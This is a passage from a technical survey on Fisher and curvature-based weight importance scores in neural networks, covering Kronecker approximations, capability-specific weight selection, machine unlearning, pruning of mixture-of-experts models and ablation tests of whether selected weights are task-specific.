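K-FAC's separate treatment of layers saves a great deal of memory, but the digit networks suggest that it can be the most harmful simplification once training is finished. Yusupov and colleagues use Kronecker products to estimate the missing interactions. They arrange the gradient of a whole group of layers in one large rectangle, ignoring where one layer ends and the next begins, and fit a sum of Kronecker products to the Fisher matrix of the group:

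$$F\approx\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,U_i\otimes V_i$$

The factors $U_i$ and $V_i$ are chosen to give the best fit, so they don't correspond to a layer's inputs and output gradients as $A$ and $S$ do. The sum is exact if it has enough terms. A short sum keeps only the strongest patterns, and Yusupov and colleagues then replace its diagonal with average squared gradients.

They checked the method against the exact Hessian of an 8,000-weight network trained on artificial data. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is one minus the ratio of the summed squared error over all entries to the sum of the Hessian's squared entries. A perfect estimate scores 100%, and a matrix of zeros scores 0%.

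| Terms in the sum | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum alone | 3.2% | 9.8% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 29.9% |
| With the diagonal replaced | 17.8% | 26.3% | 32.7% | 36.1% | 42.3% |

Even the best of these has an error about three quarters the size of the Hessian. Part of that error may come from the difference between the Hessian and the empirical Fisher, which the method approximates, rather than from the Kronecker products. Yusupov and colleagues did not run K-FAC or EK-FAC on the same network, so it's hard to say how much the interactions between layers improve the estimate.

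The approximation is rougher still for language models. Building it for a whole model with a billion weights took 40 minutes on one GPU, but with only one term in the sum. On the small network, a single term scored 3.2%, or 17.8% with the diagonal. The calculation also used only 20 batches, with one combined gradient for each. A matrix built from 20 gradients can have curvature in at most 20 directions, and combining gradients within a batch causes the error described earlier, in which opposite gradients cancel before squaring.

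Despite this, the estimates identified real interactions. In the four language models, the strongest links between attention and feed-forward layers involved the value projection, the matrix that computes what attention passes from one position to another. Yusupov and colleagues damaged all the feed-forward layers, then retrained one type of attention layer at a time. Retraining the value projections restored the most performance, but retraining the query or key projections, which determine how much weight each position gives to the others, restored little.

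They also conclude that the value projection is the most vulnerable type of layer throughout. Most of their perplexity results, which they divide by the number of weights in the layer, support this. Their accuracy tests, which they don't divide this way, give different results. The table shows the average drop in accuracy over five benchmarks, in percentage points, after they zeroed 90% of the weights in one type of layer.

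| Model | Type of layer with the largest drop | Largest drop | Drop for the value projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | First feed-forward matrix | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Value projection | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | Feed-forward up-projection | 16.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Feed-forward gate | 34.1 | 3.2 |

Dividing by size makes sense for deciding where compression does the least harm per weight removed, but it doesn't show which type of layer the model depends on most. The value projections in the Qwen models are very small, so even modest damage to them looks large per weight.

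The output projection, which writes attention's result back into the model's running state, was an exception. Its estimated curvature was low in all four models, yet perplexity rose noticeably when Yusupov and colleagues rounded or zeroed its weights together with those of other layers, especially the feed-forward up-projection. They suspect that these large changes disturb a few very large features that later layers rely on. If so, a more accurate Hessian would not have predicted the damage either, because second derivatives describe the loss only near the current weights. They propose testing this explanation by compressing the models again after spreading out or removing the large features.

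## Choosing the weights that matter for one capability

The estimates described so far measure sensitivity on one dataset. To find the weights behind a particular ability, such as arithmetic or recognizing one person's face, researchers compute an estimate on two datasets and compare the scores. The comparison rule matters as much as the estimate, because two rules applied to the same scores can select entirely different weights.

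### The target and reference sets

In most methods, the researcher picks a target dataset for the capability and a reference dataset for everything else, then scores every weight's importance on each. The researcher combines each weight's two scores and selects the weights with high combined scores. The next step is to zero, shrink, enlarge or retrain those weights and measure the model's performance on both kinds of data. A good selection changes performance on the target data with almost no effect on the reference data.

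The scores reflect whatever distinguishes the two datasets, which may not be the capability. If the target set is arithmetic word problems and the reference set is encyclopedia articles, a weight can look specific to arithmetic because it handles questions, short sentences or digits.

Overlap between the two sets is also a problem. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) tested ways of picking passages for language models to forget. With passages found by search, Llama-3.1-8B lost at most 29% of its ability to reproduce the target text, but 51% to 56% of its ability to reproduce other text it should have kept. Of six models, only OLMo-3-32B consistently forgot more of the target than of the rest. One reason is that the passages supporting one work overlap with those supporting many others. The models forgot through further training, not weight selection, but weight scores computed from the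 same passages would also reflect both the target and the other text.

Both sets can be small. He et al. removed half the hidden units in each expert of Qwen1.5-MoE, using scores computed from 32 to 512 arithmetic problems. Accuracy on new problems was 33.7% with 32 problems and 40.9% with 512. The rise was uneven (38.5% with 64 problems, 35.0% with 128), so a gap of a few points between two methods may be noise.

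### Why the highest target scores find shared weights

A model needs English to solve an arithmetic problem written in English, so a weight can score high on arithmetic without being specific to it. Suppose a problem has 100 tokens, 10 of them digits. One weight has a squared gradient of 1 on every token, and another has a squared gradient of 4 on the digits and 0 elsewhere. Their average scores are 1 and 0.4, so the general weight ranks higher. On a reference text without digits, their scores are 1 and 0. Identifying the second weight as specific to arithmetic requires both sets of scores.

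In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used Wanda's formula (weight size times input size) to score weights on arithmetic problems in five language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Zeroing the highest-scoring weights destroyed the models' ability to do math, but also their reading comprehension and general knowledge. In Llama 3.2 1B, zeroing the top 0.01% was enough to wipe out its math ability.

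The 12 hidden units that He and colleagues zeroed are a similar case. The units ranked highest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, yet zeroing them also cut accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, from 32.6% to 4.3%. He and colleagues inspected all 1,319 of the damaged model's GSM8K answers. About 31% copied the question, sometimes with names changed or words missing, and 7.5% were empty. Only 4% contained complete reasoning, compared with 60% before. This fits the earlier suggestion that the units support long answers generally rather than arithmetic specifically.

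*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why models sometimes produce nonsense after researchers train them to forget a topic. The training penalizes every word in the target text, including "get", "do" and "on", words the model also needs for all other text.

### Four ways to combine the scores

The table applies four rules to four made-up weights. Weight A supports nearly everything, B mainly supports the target, C barely matters to either set, and D mainly supports the reference set.

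| Weight | Target score | Reference score | Difference | Ratio | In the top two for the target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 10 | 1.1 | No |
| B | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| C | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 100 | No |
| D | 1 | 20 | −19 | 0.05 | No |

The researcher wants weight B, but ranking by the target score alone puts A first. Ranking by the difference between the target and comparison scores does too, because A's scores of 100 and 90 are further apart than B's scores of 10 and 1, even though B's relative gap is much larger. The difference also depends on the overall size of the gradients. If harder target text doubles every gradient, the squared-gradient scores on that text quadruple, which raises A's difference from 10 to 310 and B's from 9 to 39.

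The ratio removes shared weights like A but puts C first, although deleting C would have almost no effect. When both scores are tiny, their ratio is mostly sampling noise. Adding a small constant to the reference score helps. With a constant of 0.1, C's ratio falls to 0.1 and B's only to 9.1. Larger target gradients don't change the order of the ratios, but they push more weights over a fixed threshold.

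The last rule lists the top-scoring weights for each set and keeps those that appear only on the target list. It is unaffected by the overall size of the scores, but its result depends on the length of the lists. With lists of two, it selects B. With lists of one or three, it selects nothing, because both lists contain the same weights (A alone, or A, B and D).

Some recent methods for language models replace the yes-or-no selection with a sliding scale. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a task vector, the change in every weight when a copy of the model trains on the data to forget. Subtracting this vector from the original weights makes the model forget. The method shrinks each weight's share of the vector when its gradient on the reference set is large compared with its gradient on the target set. It can use absolute gradients or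 the diagonal Fisher for this comparison. The paper also lists a softmax version,

$$\frac{e^{|A|}}{e^{|A|}+e^{|B|}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{|B|-|A|}}$$

which depends only on the difference between the two values. For gradients of 0.001 and 0.0001 it returns 0.5002, almost the same as for two equal gradients, even though one is ten times the other. It therefore needs rescaled gradients to separate the weights at all.

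### Layers, neurons and experts

Ranking all of a network's weights together can let a few sensitive layers supply most of the selected weights, while ranking them within each layer selects the same share from each. This choice can affect conclusions about where an ability resides. Christ and colleagues found that the weights important for mathematics were spread roughly evenly through the model, and concluded that mathematical ability is distributed across its layers. But some of that evenness comes from their method, which selects the same percentage of top weights from every layer before removing those that also matter for general tasks.

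Researchers can also score groups of weights, usually the weights of one neuron in a feed-forward layer, because a neuron is simple to delete. As *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) explains, setting a neuron's activation to zero at every position has the same effect as zeroing one column of the layer's output matrix. Adding up many scores reduces sampling noise but can hide a specialized weight. Suppose a neuron has 6,000 weights, each with a reference score of 1. If one weight has a target score of 100 and the others have 1, the neuron's ratio of target to reference score is only 1.02.

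Some groups of weights are better suited than others to isolating one capability. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) compared neurons' activations on computer code with their activations on the Pile, a large collection of varied text. Feed-forward neurons were more specialized than attention neurons, and deleting whole attention heads worked worse than deleting either kind of neuron. The advantage of feed-forward neurons was large in OPT and Galactica, which were trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons) in those layers, but marginal in Pythia. The training method may therefore affect how well neurons separate code from other text.

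### Selective synaptic dampening

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Retraining without the data achieves this but takes too long to repeat for every request. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) instead shrink the weights that matter far more for the unwanted data than for the training data as a whole.

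Let $F_f$ be a weight's diagonal Fisher value on the data to forget and $F_D$ its value on all the training data. If $F_f>\alpha F_D$, the method multiplies the weight by

$$\beta=\min\left(\frac{\lambda F_D}{F_f},\,1\right)$$

and otherwise leaves it alone. The threshold $\alpha$ controls which weights change, and $\lambda$ controls how much of each one remains.

Suppose the threshold is 10, the strength is 1, and a weight has $F_f=0.5$ and $F_D=0.02$. The ratio $F_f/F_D$ is 25, which exceeds the threshold, so the method multiplies the weight by $\beta=0.02/0.5=0.04$, reducing it by 96%. If $F_D$ were 0.06, the ratio would be 8.3 and the weight would not change.

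Foster and colleagues shrank weights instead of deleting them so that weights just over the threshold would change less than highly specialized ones. At these settings, though, a weight is selected only if its ratio is above 10, so $\beta$ is always below 0.1. In general, $\beta$ is below $\lambda/\alpha$, which was at most 0.2 in the settings they report. Every selected weight therefore loses at least 80% of its size, which is close to deletion.

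The reference set includes the data to forget. This lets a developer compute $F_D$ once, keep one number per weight, and discard the training data. It also limits the ratio. If the unwanted data make up a fraction $q$ of the whole and $F_r$ is the Fisher value on the rest, then

$$F_D=qF_f+(1-q)F_r\;\ge\;qF_f$$

so $F_f/F_D$ can't exceed $1/q$. When $q$ is 1%, the largest possible ratio is 100. When $q$ is 10%, it is 10, and with a threshold of 10 the method would change nothing. Foster and colleagues note that experiments rarely forget more than 5% to 10% of the data, and leave larger requests to future work.

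They tested the method on image classifiers. The table shows results, in percent, for ResNet18, a convolutional network. Each cell lists results for the original model, a model retrained without the forgotten images, and the dampened model. The attack column shows how often a program that tries to recognize training data flags the forgotten images as training data.

| Data to forget | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy on the forgotten images | Attack |
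|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets, as one of 100 classes | 76.3 / 72.8 / 74.5 | 80.9 / 0 / 0 | 93.4 / 1.0 / 2.2 |
| Rockets, as part of a broader class | 82.5 / 81.5 / 82.4 | 79.3 / 10.7 / 2.2 | 89.4 / 3.9 / 10.8 |
| Sea, as part of a broader class | 82.4 / 81.3 / 81.7 | 96.3 / 91.5 / 75.4 | 90.8 / 52.1 / 21.8 |
| 100 random images | 90.7 / 91.5 / 88.7 | 95.3 / 94.1 / 93.6 | 75.8 / 74.2 / 72.7 |

The goal is to match the retrained model, not to reach zero. The match is good when the model forgets a whole class, and forgetting rockets changed only 1.7% of the weights. An older method that adds noise to all the weights, in proportion to their importance, cut accuracy on the other 99 classes to 1.2%. The settings that Foster and colleagues tuned on rockets and one class of vehicles worked just as well for mushrooms.

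The results for sea are worse. A retrained network still classifies most sea images correctly because it has learned from similar scenes. The dampened ResNet18 forgot too much, while a Vision Transformer with a higher threshold forgot too little. The transformer's attack rate was 82%, compared with 66% after retraining. The test on random images is almost uninformative because the original model already behaves much like the retrained one.

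*Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) introduced a version that needs no labels. It replaces Fisher information with the gradient of the size of the network's output, and its results were competitive on the same two kinds of image classifier. According to *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025), this version also divides each weight's ratio by the largest ratio in its layer, so the top weight in every layer scores exactly 1, even in a layer with no specialized weights.

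### Math Neurosurgery

To separate mathematics from general language, Christ and colleagues used the rule that compares two top lists. They computed each weight's Wanda score, which needs no gradients, on 500 problems from GSM8K and again on 500 questions from either RACE, a reading test, or MMLU, a general-knowledge test. In each layer, they listed the top $K$ percent of weights for mathematics, then removed from that list any weight that was also in the top $K$ percent for the other test.

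The rule has a peculiar effect when both lists use Wanda's score. The size of the weight, $|W|$, is the same in both lists, so only the input sizes $x_m$ (mathematics) and $x_g$ (general text) differ. If the lists have cutoffs $t_m$ and $t_g$, the rule selects a weight when

$$\frac{t_m}{x_m}<|W|\le\frac{t_g}{x_g}$$

Suppose both cutoffs are 1 and an input has size 2 on mathematics and size 1 on general text. The rule selects weights on that input with sizes between 0.5 and 1. A weight of 1.5 on the same input is just as specific to mathematics by the ratio of its two scores, but the rule excludes it because it appears on both lists. The rule therefore excludes the largest weights and selects medium-sized ones whose inputs are more active in mathematics.

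Most of the top mathematics weights were general. When Christ and colleagues took the top 15% of each layer in Llama 3.2 1B, only 1.5% to 1.8% of the model's weights remained after filtering. Zeroing these removed nearly all of the model's ability on GSM8K. Accuracy on RACE and MMLU fell by about as much as it did when they zeroed the same number of random weights. The other four models, Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, gave similar results, but the best value of $K$ ranged from 1% to 15%. They report results at the best value for each model, which makes the results look somewhat better than a value fixed in advance would.

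GSM8K requires a worked answer, while RACE and MMLU are multiple choice. The selected weights might therefore support long answers, like the 12 units in Qwen1.5-MoE, rather than math specifically. There is some evidence against this, since zeroing the weights also removed performance on MathQA, which is multiple choice, and did little harm to prediction of ordinary text. But none of the general tests required a long answer that wasn't mathematical, so this explanation remains possible.

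Christ and colleagues also enlarged the selected weights instead of deleting them, multiplying them by 1.1 in the four smaller models and by 1.01 in the largest. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3 to 6 percentage points, a relative gain of 4% to 17%, without harming performance on RACE or MMLU. On MATH, a set of harder problems, the relative gain was 5% to 35%.

These gains are much less convincing than the results from deleting weights. The GSM8K test used 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Comparing two versions of a model on the same questions is somewhat more precise. Christ and colleagues tried several multipliers and eight values of $K$ and reported the best result. Enlarging randomly chosen weights also helped some of the models.

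Two random samples of the data, each with at least 100 examples, led to selections that overlapped by about 95%. This shows that the selection is stable, but not that it is specific to mathematics. Some stability is inevitable because the size of the weight, which is half of the score, doesn't depend on the data.

### Less is MoE

The method by He and colleagues has the opposite aim of keeping one capability and deleting whatever it doesn't need. Their importance score uses only the target set, which makes sense here because weights that the target shares with other tasks are worth keeping. A hidden unit's score is the sum of the average squared gradients of all the weights entering and leaving it, divided by the width of the model's internal state.

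They compared scores by deleting half the weights in the experts of two models. The table shows average accuracy over nine tests.

| What they deleted | Score | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 43.6 | 35.9 |
| Half the experts | How often the router chose the expert | 15.7 | 17.1 |
| Half the experts | Average router weight | 12.4 | 17.1 |
| Half the experts | Size of the weights | 11.8 | 7.4 |
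| Half the experts | Squared gradients | 26.4 | 18.0 |
| Half the units in each expert | Squared gradients | 38.7 | 27.4 |
| Half the units in each layer | Squared gradients | 41.6 | 32.7 |
| Half the units in the model | Squared gradients | 43.4 | 31.6 |

(The paper prints 43.3 for the intact Qwen model, but its nine results average 43.6.)

Squared gradients are clearly the best score for choosing experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, but in OLMoE they lead by less than a point, and the average router weight does better on two of the three mathematics sets. In both models, choosing units instead of experts helps more than changing the score. The table includes the other scores only for whole experts, so it doesn't show whether squared gradients are also the best score for units.

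The choice of score made a large difference in two larger models. After He and colleagues deleted half the experts from Qwen3-30B, its average over six reasoning tests was 60.6 when they chose the experts using squared gradients and below 3 with each of the other scores, compared with 51.3 for the intact model. They suggest that deletion suppresses unhelpful behaviors, such as answering without showing any work. Some of the intact models' low scores probably do reflect how they answer rather than what they can do, since the intact Qwen3.5-35B got 92.4% on difficult mathematics problems but only 48.8% on the grade-school set.

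An average across tests can obscure large changes on individual ones. When He and colleagues ranked units across all of Qwen1.5-MoE, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 92.2% on MultiArith, another arithmetic test, but fell from 35.9% to 27.2% on GSM8K and from 59.3% to 49.0% on MMLU.

The averages also combine results from different compressed models, because the importance scores used for each test came from training data in the same domain. He et al. separately compressed Qwen1.5-MoE using only GSM8K problems, removing half the units in each expert, and ran all the tests on the resulting model. Accuracy on GSM8K was 35.0%, almost the same as before, but average accuracy fell from 59.8% to 49.4% on general knowledge and from 28.6% to 5.6% on programming. The model compressed using programming data had scored 20.9% on programming. Many of the units that were unimportant for arithmetic were therefore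 important for code.

### Fixed weights for fine-tuning

Developers can also use Fisher scores to choose which weights to train for a new task. FISH Mask, which Sung, Nair and Raffel proposed in 2021, computes the empirical Fisher on a sample of the task's data, selects the small fraction of weights with the highest values, and trains only those. The selection stays fixed during training, so a developer can store each new task as a short list of changed weights. A score computed only on the target task suits this purpose because it identifies the weights where a small change affects the task's predictions most. However, this score does not protect other abilities, which will also depend on many of the selected weights.

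Later work has mostly questioned fixing the selection before training. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models*, object that such a selection can't adapt as the model learns. Their method selects weights by Fisher information during training and adds randomness that fades over time, so that the selection depends less on noise in the early scores. They report matching full fine-tuning on three weather tasks with fewer trained weights, and beating it on regional rainfall forecasts. The method also feeds extra information about the task into the model, so these results can't be attributed to the Fisher selection alone.

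### Newer results on language models

Much of the evidence for selecting weights before unlearning comes from image classifiers or older language models. *SIMU* (2025) notes that most such studies of language used models like BERT, which fill in missing words, and that it's largely unknown whether the results carry over to models that generate text. Newer methods address these models, including *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025), which scores weights by the ratio of their gradients on the two datasets.

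A method that makes a model forget something hasn't necessarily found the weights that store it. *Understanding the Dilemma* concludes that current unlearning methods for language models either leave the knowledge recoverable or badly damage general performance. *LACUNA* (2026) cites 2025 research in which success at unlearning was not causally related to targeting the weights that localization methods pick out. It also explains that unlearning success is hard to compare with localization accuracy because nobody knows which weights store a fact in an ordinary model. *LACUNA* therefore fixes the storage location before the model sees the data.

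*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports a failed attempt to reduce the language model Llama-3.2-1B to the neurons it needs to predict Python code. Loss on Python rose quickly even when the researchers deleted only a few of the lowest-scoring neurons. After moderate further training, a model that had lost its lowest-scoring neurons did no better than one that had lost random neurons. Further training can hide differences between selections, so this doesn't prove that the scores were useless beforehand. But the researchers found no clean division between Python and non-Python neurons using these scores.

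## Testing whether the chosen weights are specific to their task

Deleting enough weights of any kind will destroy a model's mathematical ability. To claim that particular weights are specific to mathematics, researchers have to show that ablating them (zeroing them or the outputs of the components they belong to) harms the model's mathematical ability and little else. Several studies from 2026 report results of this kind, but most leave out at least one test that the claim needs.

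### What a claim of specificity needs

A set of weights is specific to a task if ablating it:

- harms the task substantially;
- leaves other tasks almost unharmed;
- harms the task more than ablating equally many random weights, or equally many weights of the same size;
- has the same effect on new datasets that test the same capability.

The comparison with equally large weights is necessary because many importance scores, including Wanda's, multiply by the size of the weight. The weights they select are larger than average, so deleting them does more damage than deleting a random set, whatever the task. The randomly chosen comparison weights should also come from the same layers as the selected ones, because damage to an early layer passes through all the later ones.

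If the target task needs long answers, some of the other tasks should too, which was not the case in Math Neurosurgery.

### Double dissociation

Some tasks lose more accuracy than others, whichever weights are damaged. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, all of which must be right. If damage lowers accuracy on each step from 99% to 95%, accuracy on the whole problem falls from about 90% to 60%, while accuracy on a one-step question falls only to 95%. The damaged weights then look specific to long problems, even though they matter equally to every step.

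In a double dissociation, ablating one set of weights harms mathematics but not reading, and ablating another set does the reverse. This rules out the explanation that mathematics is simply more fragile, because then both ablations would harm it. The term comes from neuropsychology, where researchers compare patients with different brain injuries.

But a double dissociation doesn't show that the model has separate parts for the two tasks. Suppose every weight contributes to both tasks, in proportions that range smoothly from almost all mathematics to almost all reading. Ablating the 1% at each end could produce a clean double dissociation, even though the other 98% of the weights lie in between.

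### How much overlap to expect by chance

Researchers also compare the selected sets directly. If two random selections each contain a fraction $p$ of the weights, they share a fraction $p$ of their members on average. Another common measure is intersection over union, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

Two random selections of 1% of the weights share, on average, 1% of their members, which is an IoU of about 0.5%. An overlap this small therefore looks about half as large when a paper reports it as IoU.

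Chance overlap is higher if both selections favor the same layers. If two selections each contain 1% of the network's weights and both come from the same tenth of the network, they share 10% of their weights by chance. Selections based on scores that include weight size also overlap for unrelated tasks.

Low overlap between the weights chosen for two tasks is weak evidence that the weights are specific to each task, because sets chosen at random would also overlap very little. It is more informative when compared with the overlap between sets chosen from two samples of data for the same task, which was about 95% in Math Neurosurgery.

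Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, measured overlap without gradients or curvature. They fed the same problems to a mathematics version and a general version of Qwen2.5-7B, and recorded how much each channel's output differed between the two models (a channel is one row of a weight matrix). The table shows the percentage of top-1% channels that each pair of subjects and languages shares.

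| | English math | Arabic math | English science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic math | 25.3 | | |
| English science | 67.6 | 31.3 | |
| Arabic science | 21.0 | 80.9 | 26.5 |

Two random selections of channels would share 1%, and even the least similar pair of abilities shares 21 times as many. Jin and colleagues nevertheless consider overlaps of 20% to 30% low, and conclude that the channels for different abilities are naturally disentangled. The top channels differ much more between languages than between subjects. Mathematics and science in the same language share most of their top channels, while mathematics in English and mathematics in Arabic share only a quarter.

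### Attention heads for mathematics

Some of the strongest evidence for separation comes from ablation alone. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies attention heads, the units in each attention layer that separately determine which earlier positions to draw information from. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so ablating them one at a time requires 1,024 evaluations.

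Their method needs about a tenth as many. In each trial, it switches off a random subset of heads and measures the model's accuracy. A regression then estimates how much each head contributed:

$$\hat x=\arg\min_x\ \frac{1}{2M}\,\|y-(\beta_0+\Phi x)\|^2+\lambda\|x\|_1$$

Here $y$ holds the accuracies from $M$ trials, $\Phi$ records which heads were off in each trial, $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy, and $x$ holds the estimated effect of each head. The last term pushes most effects to zero, on the assumption that only a few heads matter. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers ran 100 trials with 2% of the heads off in each, so each head was off in about two trials. They then ablated the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

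| Heads ablated in Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | Arithmetic | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen on GSM8K | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Five chosen on Arithmetic | −37.2 | −67.2 | −0.2 |
| Five at random | −6.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from two heads. Ablating them alone lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 35 points, from 78.5%. Earlier research on how the model does arithmetic had identified the same two heads, and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The model's ability to write long answers can't explain the results, because the Arithmetic test only compares the probabilities of possible answers.

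The heads for mathematics in this model therefore meet most of the criteria. The results for other models and tasks are less clear. In Llama 3.2 1B, ablating the heads chosen on GSM8K cut accuracy on that dataset from 32.9% to 10.1%, but accuracy on Arithmetic only fell from 51.7% to 49.7%, so those heads don't seem to support arithmetic in general. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the five heads chosen for programming lowered the average score on the general tests by 3.7 points. The score on one of these tests, HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell by 9.1 points.

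Ablating the selected heads did little damage to other tasks partly because the heads had been filtered. The method also finds "universal" heads, which many tasks need, and Bair and colleagues removed these from the lists before testing, which is a reasonable way to find specialized heads. Ablating one universal head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered average accuracy by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on the general tests.

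The study also does not demonstrate a double dissociation, because its detailed results omit the effect of ablating the mathematics heads on programming and of ablating the programming heads on mathematics. It compares both sets using the same four general tests, all multiple choice. Random ablation hurt GSM8K more than any other test, as one would expect if that task were fragile. Fragility is unlikely to explain the results for the mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B, however, because ablating them caused a large drop on Arithmetic, which random ablation did not harm. The study provides no comparable evidence for the programming heads.

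In the two smaller Llama models, a single head supported the format that MMLU and WMDP share, multiple-choice questions about facts. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ablating the head reduced accuracy on both tests to about 25%, the level of guessing, but hardly changed performance on the other general tests. If the researchers had tested only WMDP and those other tests, the head would have looked specific to hazardous knowledge.

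### Shared and language-specific weights

Languages are a natural test of separation because the same story can appear in each of them. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, used first-order scores to select weights in six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model separately on English, Chinese and French novels, and scored every weight by

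$$I(\theta_i)=|\theta_i|\sum_t\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i^{(t)}}\right|$$

where $t$ runs over the training steps. Taking absolute values before adding prevents positive and negative gradients from canceling, so the score doesn't vanish at a minimum of the loss.

The shared "core" was the 1% of weights with the highest total score over the three languages, taken from each component of each layer. To find the weights specific to one language, the researchers converted the scores to percentile ranks and subtracted the higher of the other two languages' ranks:

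$$S_A=P_A-\max(P_B,P_C)$$

This rule removes shared weights, but it can select weights that barely matter. A weight at the 99th percentile for English and the 60th for the other two languages scores 0.39. A weight at the 50th percentile for English and the 5th for the others scores 0.45, so it ranks higher despite being only average for English.

Zeroing the core wrecked the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. This is far worse than guessing every token with equal probability, which would give a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, roughly 150,000. The experiment shows that these weights are essential, but not that they do anything specific to language. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest ablating different percentages of weights and comparing models that perform equally badly. They also ablated random weights for comparison,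 but the score favors large weights, so ablating other, equally large weights would have been a better control.

They tested the language-specific weights indirectly, using brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. For each small region of the cortex, a regression predicted the recorded activity from the model's internal representation of the text. Ablating the core lowered the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 60% on average.

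Ablating the weights for one language had a smaller effect. In Mistral-8B, the example shown in detail, it harmed predictions most for native speakers of that language. Ablating the English or French weights affected both English and French listeners more than Chinese listeners, which fits the closer relationship between English and French.

This resembles a double dissociation extended to three languages, and the test story wasn't among the novels used for scoring. But the evidence for specificity is only relative, because Cui and colleagues rescaled each map of the cortex to run from 0 to 1 before comparing languages. They did this to combine results across models, but it discards the size of the effect. They also report that ablating the language-specific weights impaired the models selectively, but don't give perplexity for each language after each ablation, which would test the claim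 more directly. The novels differ in period, subject and style, so some "English" weights may be specific to nineteenth-century fiction.

### The same fact in different question formats

A model may use different weights to answer "What is the capital of France?" than to pick Paris from a list. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked for weights that support one fact in one format, such as an open question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence or a multiple-choice question. They trained a mask for each fact and format by gradient descent, rather than using curvature or importance scores. The mask is a yes-or-no choice for every feed-forward neuron and attention head.

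The training objective had four parts. Ablating the selected components should reduce the probability of the right answer to chance. Copying their activations into a run where meaningless characters replaced "France" should restore the answer. Neither change should affect the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format. The mask should also be small.

Elhelo and colleagues tested the masks on new wordings of the questions. For facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, ablation lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% on the chosen fact in the chosen format, and by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats or on other facts in the same format. Any two masks for the same fact therefore form a double dissociation, since each lowers accuracy mainly in its own format.

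The two kinds of control also provide evidence against the possibility that the model stores each fact in one place and uses separate weights to express it in each format. If it did, ablating the weights for a format would harm every fact in that format, and ablating the weights that store a fact would harm that fact in every format, but the controls showed neither effect.

The first masks for each fact could not overlap, because the researchers excluded components that earlier masks had selected. They then trained masks without this rule. The average IoU between formats was 0.05 for neurons, compared with 0.004 for random neurons from the same layers. Sets of equal size with these IoUs would share about 9.5% and 0.8% of their members, respectively. The masks are therefore mostly separate, but they overlap about twelve times as much as random sets do.

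The low overlap comes partly from the training objective. A neuron that serves two formats would harm both, so training tends to leave it out. The masks show that separable components exist for these facts, but most of the components that support a fact could still be shared.

Elhelo and colleagues also tested how the masks affect step-by-step reasoning, using Gemma-2-9B and facts about landmarks. They ablated whichever mask from another format did the most damage. Direct answers lost at most 8% of their accuracy, but answers after written reasoning lost 11% to 31%. The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning uses the weights for several formats. The result may also mean that the masks are less specific than they look, because training penalized harm to direct answers in the other formats but not harm to reasoning.

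In a separate experiment without masks, the researchers followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 checkpoints from its training. If the model stored each fact in a single place, it should be able to give the fact in a second format once it could give it in a first format and could handle the second format for a reasonable share of facts. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, it could not. Facts that the model first got right in a multiple-choice format were especially unlikely to carry over. This is weaker evidence for separate storage than it seems, because a model that has partly learned a fact may be able to pick the answer from a list but not produce it.

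### Fisher scores from random tokens

Few of these studies test curvature estimates. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (Xia, 2026) uses diagonal Fisher values to decide how strongly to merge each layer of two models. Xia computes these values from eight sequences of 64 random tokens and states that they rank the layers in much the same order as values computed from data in the relevant domain. If so, the values may not measure anything specific to that domain.

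The paper gives no figures for the agreement, so it's hard to know how close the two rankings are. The scores also come from the empirical Fisher, with the random tokens as labels. A model gives nearly all random tokens a very low probability, so its errors are large everywhere, and the scores mostly reflect how strongly each layer can affect the output.

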